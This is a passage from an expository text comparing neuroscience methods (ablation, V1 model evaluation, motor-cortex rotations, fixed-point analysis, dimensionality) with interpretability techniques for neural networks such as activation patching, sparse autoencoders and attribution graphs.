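As in the trained fly model, the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the original activation. The distinction between permissive and instructive roles helps explain why. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x + s − 10), where x is always 10 and s carries the information. Setting x to zero silences the unit for every s up to 10, so x looks crucial, but replacing x with its average, also 10, changes nothing. Zero ablation resembles the sudden silencing of Nif because it removes a constant drive as well as any information, whereas replacing an activation with its average keeps the drive.

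The average can be unnatural too. If an activation is 0 for half of the inputs and 20 for the other half, its average of 10 never occurs in normal operation. Activation patching avoids this for a single unit by using a value from a real run, but that value may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the network's activity.

Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda (2024) for evidence that the results of activation patching also depend on how researchers alter the input and how they measure the output. When a model chooses between two words whose scores differ by d, the probability of the preferred word is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). An ablation that halves d from 8 to 4 therefore lowers the probability only from 99.97% to 98.2%. A researcher who measures the score difference could report that the component supplies half of the evidence, while one who measures probability in the same experiment could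 report that removing it hardly matters.

### Steering through unused pathways

Steering can mislead in the same way as stimulation. If steering a model along a direction makes it write about a topic, that direction is sufficient to change the output under those conditions. But as with neurons A and B, the network may not normally use it for that purpose.

Subspace patching is a more precise method. Instead of adding an arbitrary amount, a researcher replaces the part of the activations that lies along one direction with its value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can still activate a dormant pathway.

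To see how, consider a layer with two activations, a and b. Activation a distinguishes two kinds of input, since it is −1 on one and 1 on the other, while b is 0 on both. Suppose later layers ignore a and add b to the output. Then neither activation normally affects the network's response to these inputs.

Now a researcher patches the diagonal direction, along which a and b rise together. Position along the diagonal depends on a + b, which is −1 in the original run and 1 in the other. To match the other run, the patch adds 1 to both a and b.

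| Values replaced | a | b | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b only | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The patch uses information in one direction to change activity along another, which the network never does itself. The researcher therefore only seems to have found a single direction that both represents the difference between the inputs and controls the output. One warning sign is that replacing part of the layer has an effect but replacing the whole layer does not.

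Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of such cases, arguing that the proposed definition of an illusion also applied to some intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The example above shows that a successful patch can mislead, but not how often this happens in language models or which test best identifies it. A researcher can at least check whether the patched activations resemble those in ordinary runs, and whether the same direction works on inputs not used to find it.

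A direction can also detect a concept well without being the best way to make a model express it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Simple directions, calculated as the difference between average activations with and without a concept, were among the best at detecting it. But an ordinary written prompt was better than any steering method tested at getting the models to write about the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The comparison tested control rather than mechanism, so a model could still use a direction that steers it poorly.

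### From causal relevance to causal role

Changing a part by degrees can help determine its causal role as well as its causal relevance. Suppose a unit g, normally at 1, affects how a circuit responds to an input x. It might multiply the input, so that the output is gx, or it might offset a threshold, so that the output is max(0, x + 4g − 4). For any x between 0 and 4, both circuits output x when g is 1 and nothing when g is 0. Ablating g would therefore show that it matters but would not distinguish the circuits. Doubling g would distinguish them, because the first would output 2x and the second x + 4.

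| Input x | Output with g = 1, both circuits | Output with g = 2, multiplication | Output with g = 2, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In the multiplying circuit, the increase grows with the input. In the other circuit, it is 4 for both inputs.

The monkey experiments contain a similar clue in the curve relating choices to motion strength. Silencing MT flattened this curve, as expected if MT supplies the evidence. When Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP, the curve mainly shifted to one side, as if the monkeys had begun each trial with a preference. But they silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, and LIP in the other hemisphere also carries evidence for and against both choices. Losing one of two areas that accumulate evidence could therefore also shift the curve, so its shape does not settle what LIP computes.

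## How much of visual cortex activity is explained

Silencing and stimulation show whether an animal's behaviour depends on a group of neurons. Vision researchers have also tried to explain neurons' activity by predicting how each cell responds to any image. They have concentrated on the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes.

### Neurons as feature detectors

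In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Many of the cells hardly responded to spots of light but fired strongly when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared in a small part of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel classified these cells as simple or complex. A simple cell has elongated ON regions, where light makes it fire, next to OFF regions, where darkness makes it fire. A complex cell also responds best to one orientation, but it responds to both light and dark bars throughout its receptive field. InformIT's *The Visual System and the Brain* describes this work as the greatest single influence on how neuroscientists studied the brain in the second half of the twentieth century.

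In *Single units and sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow, who co-authored the veto scheme for motion detection, generalized such findings into a theory of perception. He proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons. In his account, each of these neurons represents a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word, and a higher firing rate indicates greater certainty that the pattern is present. On this view, physiologists explain a neuron by finding the feature that triggers it. However, the microprocessor's "tuned" transistors show how a tuning curve can mislead.

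### The standard model

The standard model of a simple cell has two stages:

r = f(k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + … + kₙsₙ)

Each s is the brightness of one point in the image relative to the average, and each k is the weight the cell gives that point. The weights together form a linear filter. The nonlinearity f typically sets negative sums to zero and squares positive ones, and r is the predicted firing rate.

To estimate the filter, experimenters show the animal random noise and average the images that came just before each spike. This fails for complex cells, because a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place both cause spikes and cancel out in the average. The usual model of a complex cell has two filters, offset by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. For a grating at the preferred orientation, the outputs are proportional to cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the position of the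 stripes. Since cos²θ + sin²θ is always 1, the response doesn't depend on where the stripes fall.

A later addition, normalisation, divides a cell's response by the activity of its neighbours. Suppose the response is u²/(1 + n), where u is the filter's output and n is the total activity of the local population. If a bar gives u = 2 and n = 4, the response is 0.8. If adding a second pattern raises n to 9 without changing u, the response falls to 0.4. Real V1 cells are suppressed in this way by patterns that have no visible effect on their own.

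### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

Researchers usually score these models by explained variance, which is the share of the variation in a neuron's responses that the model predicts:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the responses)

Even a perfect model of how a neuron responds to images will explain less than 100% of the variance in its responses, because the response varies each time the same image is shown. Suppose a neuron's average response varies from image to image with a variance of 4, and its response to any one image varies between presentations with a variance of 6. The total variance is 10, so a model whose only input is the image can explain at most 40% of it, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model that explains 2 of the 10 units explains 20% of the total variance but 50% of the explainable variance.

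If the experimenters average ten presentations of each image, the noise variance falls to 0.6 and the ceiling rises to 4/4.6, or 87%. The same model then explains 43% of the total variance but still 50% of the explainable variance, so two studies can report very different totals for equally good models. Some studies report correlations instead. After a linear fit, the explained variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 means the model explains only 49% of the variance.

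The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. If half of the noise in the example comes from other neurons' activity, a model that also receives that activity could explain up to 7 of the 10 units.

### The estimate of 15 per cent

Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005) that researchers had not yet explained as much as 85% of V1's function. Olshausen gives the calculation in his slides, *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* Existing models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the responses of the cells studied, and physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of V1's cells. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16% of V1's function explained.

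The 40% comes from estimates of how many cells physiologists had missed. Olshausen estimated that they missed 5 to 10% of cells because their spikes are too small to detect, 5 to 10% because they seem not to respond to visual stimuli, and 50 to 60% because they fire too rarely. He allowed for some overlap between these groups and called the 40% generous.

A physiologist who moves an electrode through the cortex listening for spikes will tend to find the most active cells. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, and the physiologist notices only cells that fire faster than the mean. The sample will contain 37% of the cells, and their average rate will be 2 spikes per second, twice the true average. Estimates based on the brain's energy supply suggest that cortical neurons average less than about 1 spike per second, yet many studies reported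 rates well above this even without a stimulus.

Biased sampling was the first of five problems on Olshausen and Field's list. The second was the use of simple stimuli such as bars, spots and gratings. In a nonlinear system, the responses to simple stimuli don't determine the response to a combination of them. Nobody can test every image either, because even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 grey levels has 2³⁸⁴ versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. The third was that researchers tended to publish cases in which a theory worked. The division into simple and complex cells might also result from testing cells with bars.

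The fourth problem was context. Signals from the eye reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the middle of the brain, but they make up less than 5% of the excitatory input to the layer that receives them. Most of the rest comes from other cortical neurons. Olshausen cited an experiment in which ongoing activity in the population could account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's responses. Many scoring methods would treat much of this variation as noise, but Olshausen thought a theory of V1 should explain it.

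Fifth, the models did poorly on natural scenes. They often missed whole bursts of activity, and Olshausen doubted that adjusting the nonlinearity would fix this.

The 15% figure is a rough indication at best. The multiplication assumes that the models explain nothing about the unsampled cells. If they worked equally well on those cells, they would explain 30 to 40% of the variance across all cells. The calculation also uses explained variance as a measure of understanding, which is questionable, especially for newer models.

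### A more favourable assessment

Olshausen also contributed to a joint review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* His co-authors were mostly more optimistic. The review included these results:

| Cells | Stimulus | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One retinal ganglion cell | Flickering spot | 81% of the total |
| V1 | Simulated natural viewing | about 40% of the explainable variance |
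| V4, a later visual area | Natural images | about 10% of the explainable variance (unpublished) |

The high score in the retina was for a single contrast, and the model would have done much worse if the contrast had changed. In V1, the models were good at predicting which features a cell prefers. For complex cells in cats, the predicted preferred orientation was within 3.6° of the measured one on average. Another experiment compared a simple cell's responses to 500 photographs with the predictions of a purely linear filter. The correlation was 0.73, so the filter explained about 53% of the variance, though this was the best-predicted cell in the study.

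Carandini and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had yet built a V1 model with most of the known nonlinear mechanisms, such as adaptation and suppression from the surrounding image, and tested it on natural films. Known mechanisms that modellers had left out could therefore explain the missing variance. This is a reasonable defence of the standard model, but if it is right, adding those mechanisms should close most of the gap. The review also acknowledged that success with simple cells could be guaranteed by definition, because if a simple cell must add up its inputs linearly, any cell that fails this test is classified as complex.

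The contributors disagreed about how to make progress. Some preferred to fit models using simple stimuli and use natural scenes only for testing. They cited Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out the equations for the spike by holding a cell's voltage at fixed levels instead of imitating natural inputs. Others thought it might be hopeless to characterise cells in later visual areas with simple stimuli, at least until researchers had explored those areas widely with natural scenes.

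### Deep networks and digital twins

Deep networks can fit nonlinearities that nobody has specified in advance. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) predicted monkeys' V1 responses using either the features of a network trained to recognise objects or a network trained directly on the recordings. Each method explained about half of the explainable variance. This is higher than the 40% in the 2005 review, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Cadena and colleagues used briefly flashed still images.

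Newer models, called digital twins, simulate thousands of neurons from particular animals. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes one trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. Part of the network is shared across mice and learns how mouse visual cortex processes video in general, so adapting the model to another mouse takes only a little new data. The noise-corrected correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses was roughly 25 to 46% higher than that of an earlier leading model. We can't tell from this relative improvement how much remains unexplained. For example, a rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 is a 40% improvement, but it leaves about half of the explainable variance unaccounted for.

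The model also predicted responses to types of stimulus absent from its training, including moving dots and noise patterns. This is stronger evidence than a high score on additional natural video, because the filters in earlier V1 models predicted responses best for the type of stimulus used to fit them. Wang and colleagues could also predict anatomical properties, such as cell type, from the fitted values for each neuron. More recent models of mouse visual cortex can use the animal's behaviour and the activity of other recorded neurons as inputs, much as Olshausen recommended.

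### Prediction and understanding

In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2020) argues that deep network models gain accuracy by giving up understanding. She borrows a criterion from physics: scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The linear filter meets this criterion because anyone who looks at it can see that more light in the ON region will increase the response. A deep network also contains a function relating images to responses, but the function is spread over so many weights that nobody can read it this way. Perfect prediction isn't enough to meet the criterion either, so an oracle that predicted every observation would also fail.

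The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives a similar warning from astronomy. A transformer trained on simulated orbits could predict the planets' movements but did not learn the laws behind them.

An accurate model makes new experiments possible, and these can reveal something intelligible about neurons even if the model's weights are hard to read. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues used a network to design the image that should most excite each neuron in a mouse's V1, then showed the images to the same mouse. The neurons responded more strongly to these images than to those designed with a linear model. Many of the images contained corners or checkerboards instead of the simple stripes that the standard model predicts.

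This weakens the claim of a trade-off but doesn't refute it. Chirimuuta allows that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and knowledge, so better methods for analysing networks could make the models more intelligible. Until then, a deep network's score is most useful as a benchmark. If the network explains 50% of the explainable variance and a simple model explains 40%, the simple model misses at least ten percentage points of variance that depends on the stimulus. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience*, note that "interpretability" means different things in the two fields.

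### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Interpretability researchers also use explained variance to score how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations. The same input always produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the ceiling is practically 100% and any shortfall is reconstruction error. But the task is also easier than predicting V1 activity, because the autoencoder receives the activations it has to reproduce, while a V1 model receives only the image.

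In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each autoencoder explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, with fewer than 300 features active at a time on average. Even the largest, with 34 million features, was incomplete. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Sparse autoencoders more easily find features that are often active, just as recordings in V1 more easily find neurons that fire often.

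A reconstruction can also explain most of the variance in a layer and still lose much of the model's performance. Suppose one direction in the layer has a variance of 99 but no effect on later layers, while another has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variance, but the model can no longer get the answer from it. Researchers therefore also run the model on the reconstructed activations and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports this test for GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million items. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

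The missing part has structure. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that reconstructions in the small model GPT-2 disturbed its predictions about two to four and a half times as much as random changes of the same size. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error. Larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, so enlarging the autoencoder alone may not remove it.

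Attribution graphs try to explain how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a substitute for some of the model's layers, which uses sparse features to predict the layers' output from their inputs, and then trace how the features influence one another. When the substitute ran on its own, its most likely next word matched the original model's about half the time. To study a prompt, the researchers correct the substitute's errors so that its output matches the original model's exactly. These corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes", which influence the answer but have no interpretation.

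They also copy the attention patterns from the original run, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this is not an estimate of how much of the model's ordinary behaviour they could explain. Most of the detailed accounts they published were of successes, and they cautioned that even these captured only a small part of the mechanisms involved.

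## Population dynamics and fixed points in recurrent networks

Models of the visual cortex are meant to describe which images make each neuron fire. Physiologists long asked a similar question about the motor cortex, which helps control movement. They wanted to know whether its neurons represent the hand's direction, its speed, muscle force or something else. They disagreed, partly because many of these neurons raise and lower their firing rates several times during a single reach.

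Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, contrasted two kinds of explanation. In the traditional kind, each neuron's firing rate is a function of the movement:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(hand velocity, target position, …)

In the other kind, the population's present activity determines how it will change next:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r lists the firing rates of all the neurons, dr/dt is how fast they are changing, and u is input from outside. This is a dynamical system. Its state at any moment is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and over time the point traces a path. A pendulum is also a dynamical system, since its present position and velocity determine the rest of its swing. A neuron in a system like the motor cortex may appear tuned to some property of the movement, but only incidentally. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), the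 idea that the motor cortex is a dynamical system goes back at least to 1992, but researchers could hardly test it without recordings from many neurons.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

Churchland and colleagues recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. The monkeys reached for targets on a screen, some in straight lines only and some also around barriers, after a delay that gave them time to prepare. The researchers first used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of activity that account for the most variance, and kept the top six. Within these six dimensions they looked for the plane in which the state rotated most strongly. A steady rotation satisfies

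dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

so that x pushes y up, y pushes x down, and the state circles at a speed of ω radians per second.

The neural state rotated in the same direction for all of a monkey's reaches, even those in opposite directions, and completed about one to one and a half cycles. Activity during the delay set the starting point of the rotation, and therefore its size and phase. The plane with the strongest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70%.

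A reach is not rhythmic, so the researchers simulated how rotations could produce one. They added two rotations with fixed frequencies, varying only their sizes and phases from reach to reach. The sum matched a shoulder muscle's activity with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The model unexpectedly predicts that the state should not rotate faster during faster reaches. In one monkey the speed was 9.8 radians per second for slow reaches and 8.8 for fast ones, and in another it was 13.5 and 12.2. Fast reaches had larger rotations instead. Neither the muscles nor simulated neurons tuned to velocity or to a mixture of movement properties showed consistent rotation.

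### What the rotations show

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, gave a simpler explanation for rotations, which may mean only that neurons reach their peak firing rates in a consistent order. For example, if one neuron's firing rate follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

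Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed 218 neurons from the original data and sorted them by when their activity peaked. A wave of activity passed through the population in roughly the same order for all 108 types of reach. They then simulated neurons that each produced a single bump of activity, one millisecond after the previous neuron, with random heights unrelated to movement. Churchland and colleagues' analysis found rotations in this simulation too, though with its default settings it did so only after Lebedev and colleagues made the wave start later in some conditions. Those settings subtract each neuron's average response across conditions, which removes nearly all the activity when the conditions look alike. When the simulated neurons all peaked together, the rotations disappeared.

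This result undermines the comparison with velocity-tuned neurons. Lebedev and colleagues cite a simulation by Michaels and colleagues in which neurons tuned to direction also produced rotations when their responses followed a consistent sequence. Rotations therefore don't rule out tuning. They also don't show whether the motor cortex generates the sequence or receives it from elsewhere. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) attributes the rotations to waves of activity. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) found rotations while monkeys corrected for a push on the arm. They also occurred in the somatosensory cortex, which processes signals from the body, so feedback from the limb may help produce them. But this feedback can't explain the rotations at the start of a reach, because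 Churchland and colleagues saw about 150 milliseconds of rotation before the hand moved.

A later experiment tested whether animals could override these dynamics. *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, by Pecchia, describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh challenged animals to run a natural sequence of motor cortex activity backwards. The researchers used a brain–computer interface, which turns recorded activity into the movement of a cursor, so they could choose which activity the animals had to produce. The animals could see how to do it and earned rewards for success, but they could not change the sequence within one to two hours. This is better evidence for dynamics than a plot of rotations, because a sequence that merely suited one task should have been easier to alter. The experiment doesn't identify which connections impose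 the order.

The activity can also pause. Yin (2025) studied people who moved a cursor through such an interface. During long movements, the activity began from the same state as during short ones in the same direction, but then held steady. A fixed sequence that always runs to its end would not pause this way.

### Finding fixed points

The weights of a trained artificial network specify its dynamics exactly, so nobody has to infer them from recordings. But a recurrent network with hundreds of units can still be hard to understand. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for its fixed points, which are states the network stays in once it reaches them.

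If dx/dt = F(x), a fixed point is any state x where F(x) = 0. To find these states, a researcher defines

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer starts from many states, usually ones the network visits during its task, and adjusts each one to make q as small as possible. Some searches end where q is small but not zero. These are slow points, where the state lingers before moving on.

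The next step is to find out what happens near each point. For a small displacement d from a fixed point x*, the dynamics are almost linear:

dd/dt ≈ J d

The matrix J contains the slopes of F at x*. A displacement along an eigenvector of J keeps its direction and scales as e^(λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The displacement shrinks if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and lasts a long time if λ is near zero. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces rotation.

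A single unit that excites itself is enough to show the method:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. With one unit, J is the slope of F, which is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)).

| Fixed point | Slope | Small displacements |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | −0.83 | Shrink |
| 0 | +1 | Grow |
| +0.96 | −0.83 | Shrink |

The unit settles at either −0.96 or +0.96 and stays there, so it stores one bit. The unstable point at 0 is the boundary between these two states. An input pulse that pushes the unit from −0.96 to +0.1 flips the bit, because the unit then climbs to +0.96 without further input. If a weaker pulse pushes it only to −0.1, it returns to −0.96.

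Simulating the unit would almost never reveal that boundary, because the state moves away from it, but minimising q does. Starting from 0.3, the unit's state rises to 0.96, while the search moves down to 0, where q is also zero.

### Selecting colour or motion

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used the method to explain how a brain might ignore irrelevant information. Two monkeys watched moving dots of two colours. A cue told them whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. During the task, the researchers recorded neurons in and around the frontal eye field, in the prefrontal cortex. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the choice, the motion, the colour and the cue, so the researchers used regression to find a separate direction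 in state space for each of the four.

The recordings showed that motion signals reached the prefrontal cortex in both monkeys even when motion was irrelevant, contrary to the common hypothesis that the brain filters out irrelevant signals earlier. Strong irrelevant motion moved the population's state further along the motion direction than moderate relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the choice. The directions for motion and choice also each stayed much the same across contexts. One monkey showed the same pattern for colour, but the other's colour data were ambiguous and could have fitted early filtering.

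Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and learned to output +1 or −1. The researchers did not specify how it should do this. The network's population activity resembled the monkeys' in its main features. One clear difference was that its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input, while the monkeys' faded before the dots disappeared.

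In each context the network had a row of fixed points approximating a line attractor, a line along which the state can rest anywhere. As evidence accumulated, the state moved along the line towards a stable point at either end that represented a choice. At each fixed point, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the rest were strongly negative. The state's position along the line therefore represented the running total of the evidence, while displacements in every other direction decayed.

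A two-dimensional example shows how such a network can select an input. Let c be the position along the line and m the distance from it, with

dc/dt = km and dm/dt = −m

After a pulse, m shrinks to zero and c changes by k times m's initial value. Suppose k is 1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. A motion pulse raises both c and m by 1, while a colour pulse raises c by 1 and lowers m by 1.

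| Pulse | Immediate change in c | Lasting change, motion context | Lasting change, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both pulses first move the state equally far along the line. The network's dynamics then double the effect of the relevant pulse and cancel the effect of the irrelevant one. The lasting change is the pulse's projection onto the vector (1, k), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. In their network, as in this example, context changed the selection vector but not the incoming signals.

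They also trained a version of the network with only strong signals and no internal noise, so it didn't need to add up evidence for long. This network had a saddle point instead of a line attractor, and its state quickly moved from there to one choice or the other. It still selected inputs with a selection vector, so the details of training changed the arrangement of fixed points but not the selection mechanism.

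### Other mechanisms for the same recordings

This analysis explains the trained network but does not establish whether the monkeys' brains used the same mechanism. In the example, the selection vector could stay at (1, 1) in both contexts if the motion pulse changed instead, raising m when motion was relevant and lowering it when it was not. The lasting effects would still be 2 and 0.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models with linear dynamics directly to the monkey recordings, without training a network on the task. A model in which the recurrent dynamics changed between contexts fitted the data as well as one in which the inputs changed subtly, so the data allow both explanations. Mante's earlier argument against strong filtering of the inputs still holds, but a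 small change in the inputs can be enough if the dynamics amplify it. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the activity first accumulates along a line and later rotates, which a single fixed direction for choice would not capture.

Different animals may also use different mechanisms. Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained many rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds. They showed mathematically that, under assumptions their data supported, any network performing the task must change the selection vector, the part of the input along the line attractor, the part of the input off it, or some combination of these. The rats all performed well but used different combinations. Averaging their data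 could therefore produce a mechanism that none of them uses, much as averaging conductances can produce a neuron unlike any in the sample. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, study these mechanisms in networks with deliberately simple connections.

### What separately trained networks share

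Artificial networks let researchers check how much a solution depends on the network that learned it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) compared many recurrent networks of different designs trained on three tasks. The geometry of the networks' activity, meaning which states lay close together, depended strongly on the type of unit and its nonlinearity, but the arrangement of fixed points varied far less. Networks that learned to produce a sine wave had similar oscillations near their fixed points. Networks that learned a task like the monkeys' accumulated evidence in similar ways, although they differed in how many dimensions they used to do so.

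A researcher who compared only the geometry could wrongly conclude that two networks work differently when they share a mechanism. But the comparison here required networks with the same number of fixed points, which the vast majority had but networks trained on harder tasks may not. Agreement between artificial networks is also weak evidence about an animal, which learned under different conditions. Even animals trained on the same task can differ, as the rats did.

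### Errors from unrecorded neurons

Neuroscientists often train a network to reproduce recorded activity rather than to perform a task, then analyse its fixed points as if they were the brain's. In 2024 Qian and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew. A model fitted to only some of a circuit's neurons could reproduce those neurons' activity and still have attractors that the circuit lacked.

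A neuron with unseen inputs shows how this happens. Suppose its activity follows dx/dt = −x + input, and a chain of hidden neurons, firing one after another, keeps the input at 1 for two seconds. The recorded activity stays at 1 throughout. A modeller who doesn't know about the chain might fit

dx/dt = −x + wx

The activity is constant only if w is 1, which makes every value of x a fixed point and makes the neuron seem to sustain itself. In the real circuit, w is 0 and the memory is in the chain.

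A perturbation could correct the mistake, but more recordings of the same neuron would not. If an experimenter briefly pushes the activity down to 0.5, the fitted model predicts that it will stay there, while in the real circuit the hidden neurons bring it back towards 1. Mante and colleagues avoided this error because they trained their network on the task and could analyse all its units, but they had no guarantee that it had learned the monkeys' solution.

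### Fixed points in language models

Interpretability researchers can most easily apply the method to networks that repeatedly update a fixed-size state with the same rule. It helps most when only a few directions are slow. If two eigenvalues of a thousand-unit network are −0.01 and the rest are near −1, activity along the other 998 directions mostly disappears within a few time units, and two numbers describe the network's memory. If hundreds of directions are slow, a list of fixed points may be no easier to understand than the weights.

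Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found such a simple case in recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* reports that the networks kept a running total of the evidence along an approximate line attractor. The same mechanism appeared in several network designs. Each word is a new input that changes F, so researchers must choose an input to hold constant while they search for fixed points.

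Fixed-point analysis suits transformers less well. Hu and colleagues include paths through state space among the mechanisms interpretability researchers might look for, but only for computations that are recurrent or extend over time. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may not be fixed for the next. While generating text, it can also use stored activations from earlier words, and this store grows with each word.

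In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) nevertheless treated the layers of a language model as successive moments in time. They found that the model's activations followed a curved path and, in the early layers, behaved somewhat as if drawn to an attractor. This description of how activations move is much less specific than the selection vector, which predicts the lasting effect of any small input.

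## Why neural recordings look low-dimensional

Churchland and colleagues reduced their motor cortex recordings to six patterns of activity before they looked for rotations. Physiologists can often do this because a few patterns usually account for much of the activity in hundreds of recorded neurons. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result across 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. In one case, 12 patterns were enough to summarise 993 recorded units. This might mean that the circuits work in a simple way, but a simple experiment can produce the same result in a complicated circuit.

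### Counting dimensions

Researchers usually find these patterns with principal component analysis. Each pattern, or component, gives every neuron a weight, and the population's activity at any moment is approximately a sum of the components, each scaled by a different amount. The first component accounts for as much of the variance as possible, the second for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one component describes both.

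The participation ratio turns the components' variances, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, into a single number:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four components have variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the participation ratio is 10²/30, or about 3.3 dimensions. It would be 4 if the variances were equal, and 1 if a single component had all the variance. Gao and colleagues found that the ratio often matches the number of components needed to explain about 80% of the variance.

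The participation ratio can differ from the number of quantities the neurons represent. Suppose each of 100 neurons fires only when an animal faces its own 3.6° slice of the compass, and the animal faces every direction equally often. One number, the heading, determines all of the activity, yet the participation ratio is 99. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, calls the number of quantities represented the intrinsic dimensionality, and what the participation ratio measures the embedding dimensionality. Perich argues that activity can be low-dimensional in one sense and high-dimensional in the other, so some studies that appear to disagree do not.

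### A limit set by the task

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argued that the experiment itself limits the dimensionality. When a monkey reaches for a single target, the reach lasts a time T, and the population's activity needs a time τ, its correlation length, to change appreciably. The path of the activity can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times. If the monkey reaches at many angles, the activity also changes gradually with the angle, over a correlation length Δ, so a full circle of 2π radians allows about 2π/Δ new directions.

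The activity explores the most dimensions if its changes with time and with angle are independent, so the two numbers multiply. Gao and colleagues later proved that

D ≤ (0.8 × T/τ) × (0.8 × 2π/Δ)

where 0.8 is approximately √(2/π). Any further parameter, such as a second angle, adds another factor of the same form. They call the right-hand side the neural task complexity. The dimensionality also can't exceed the number of recorded neurons.

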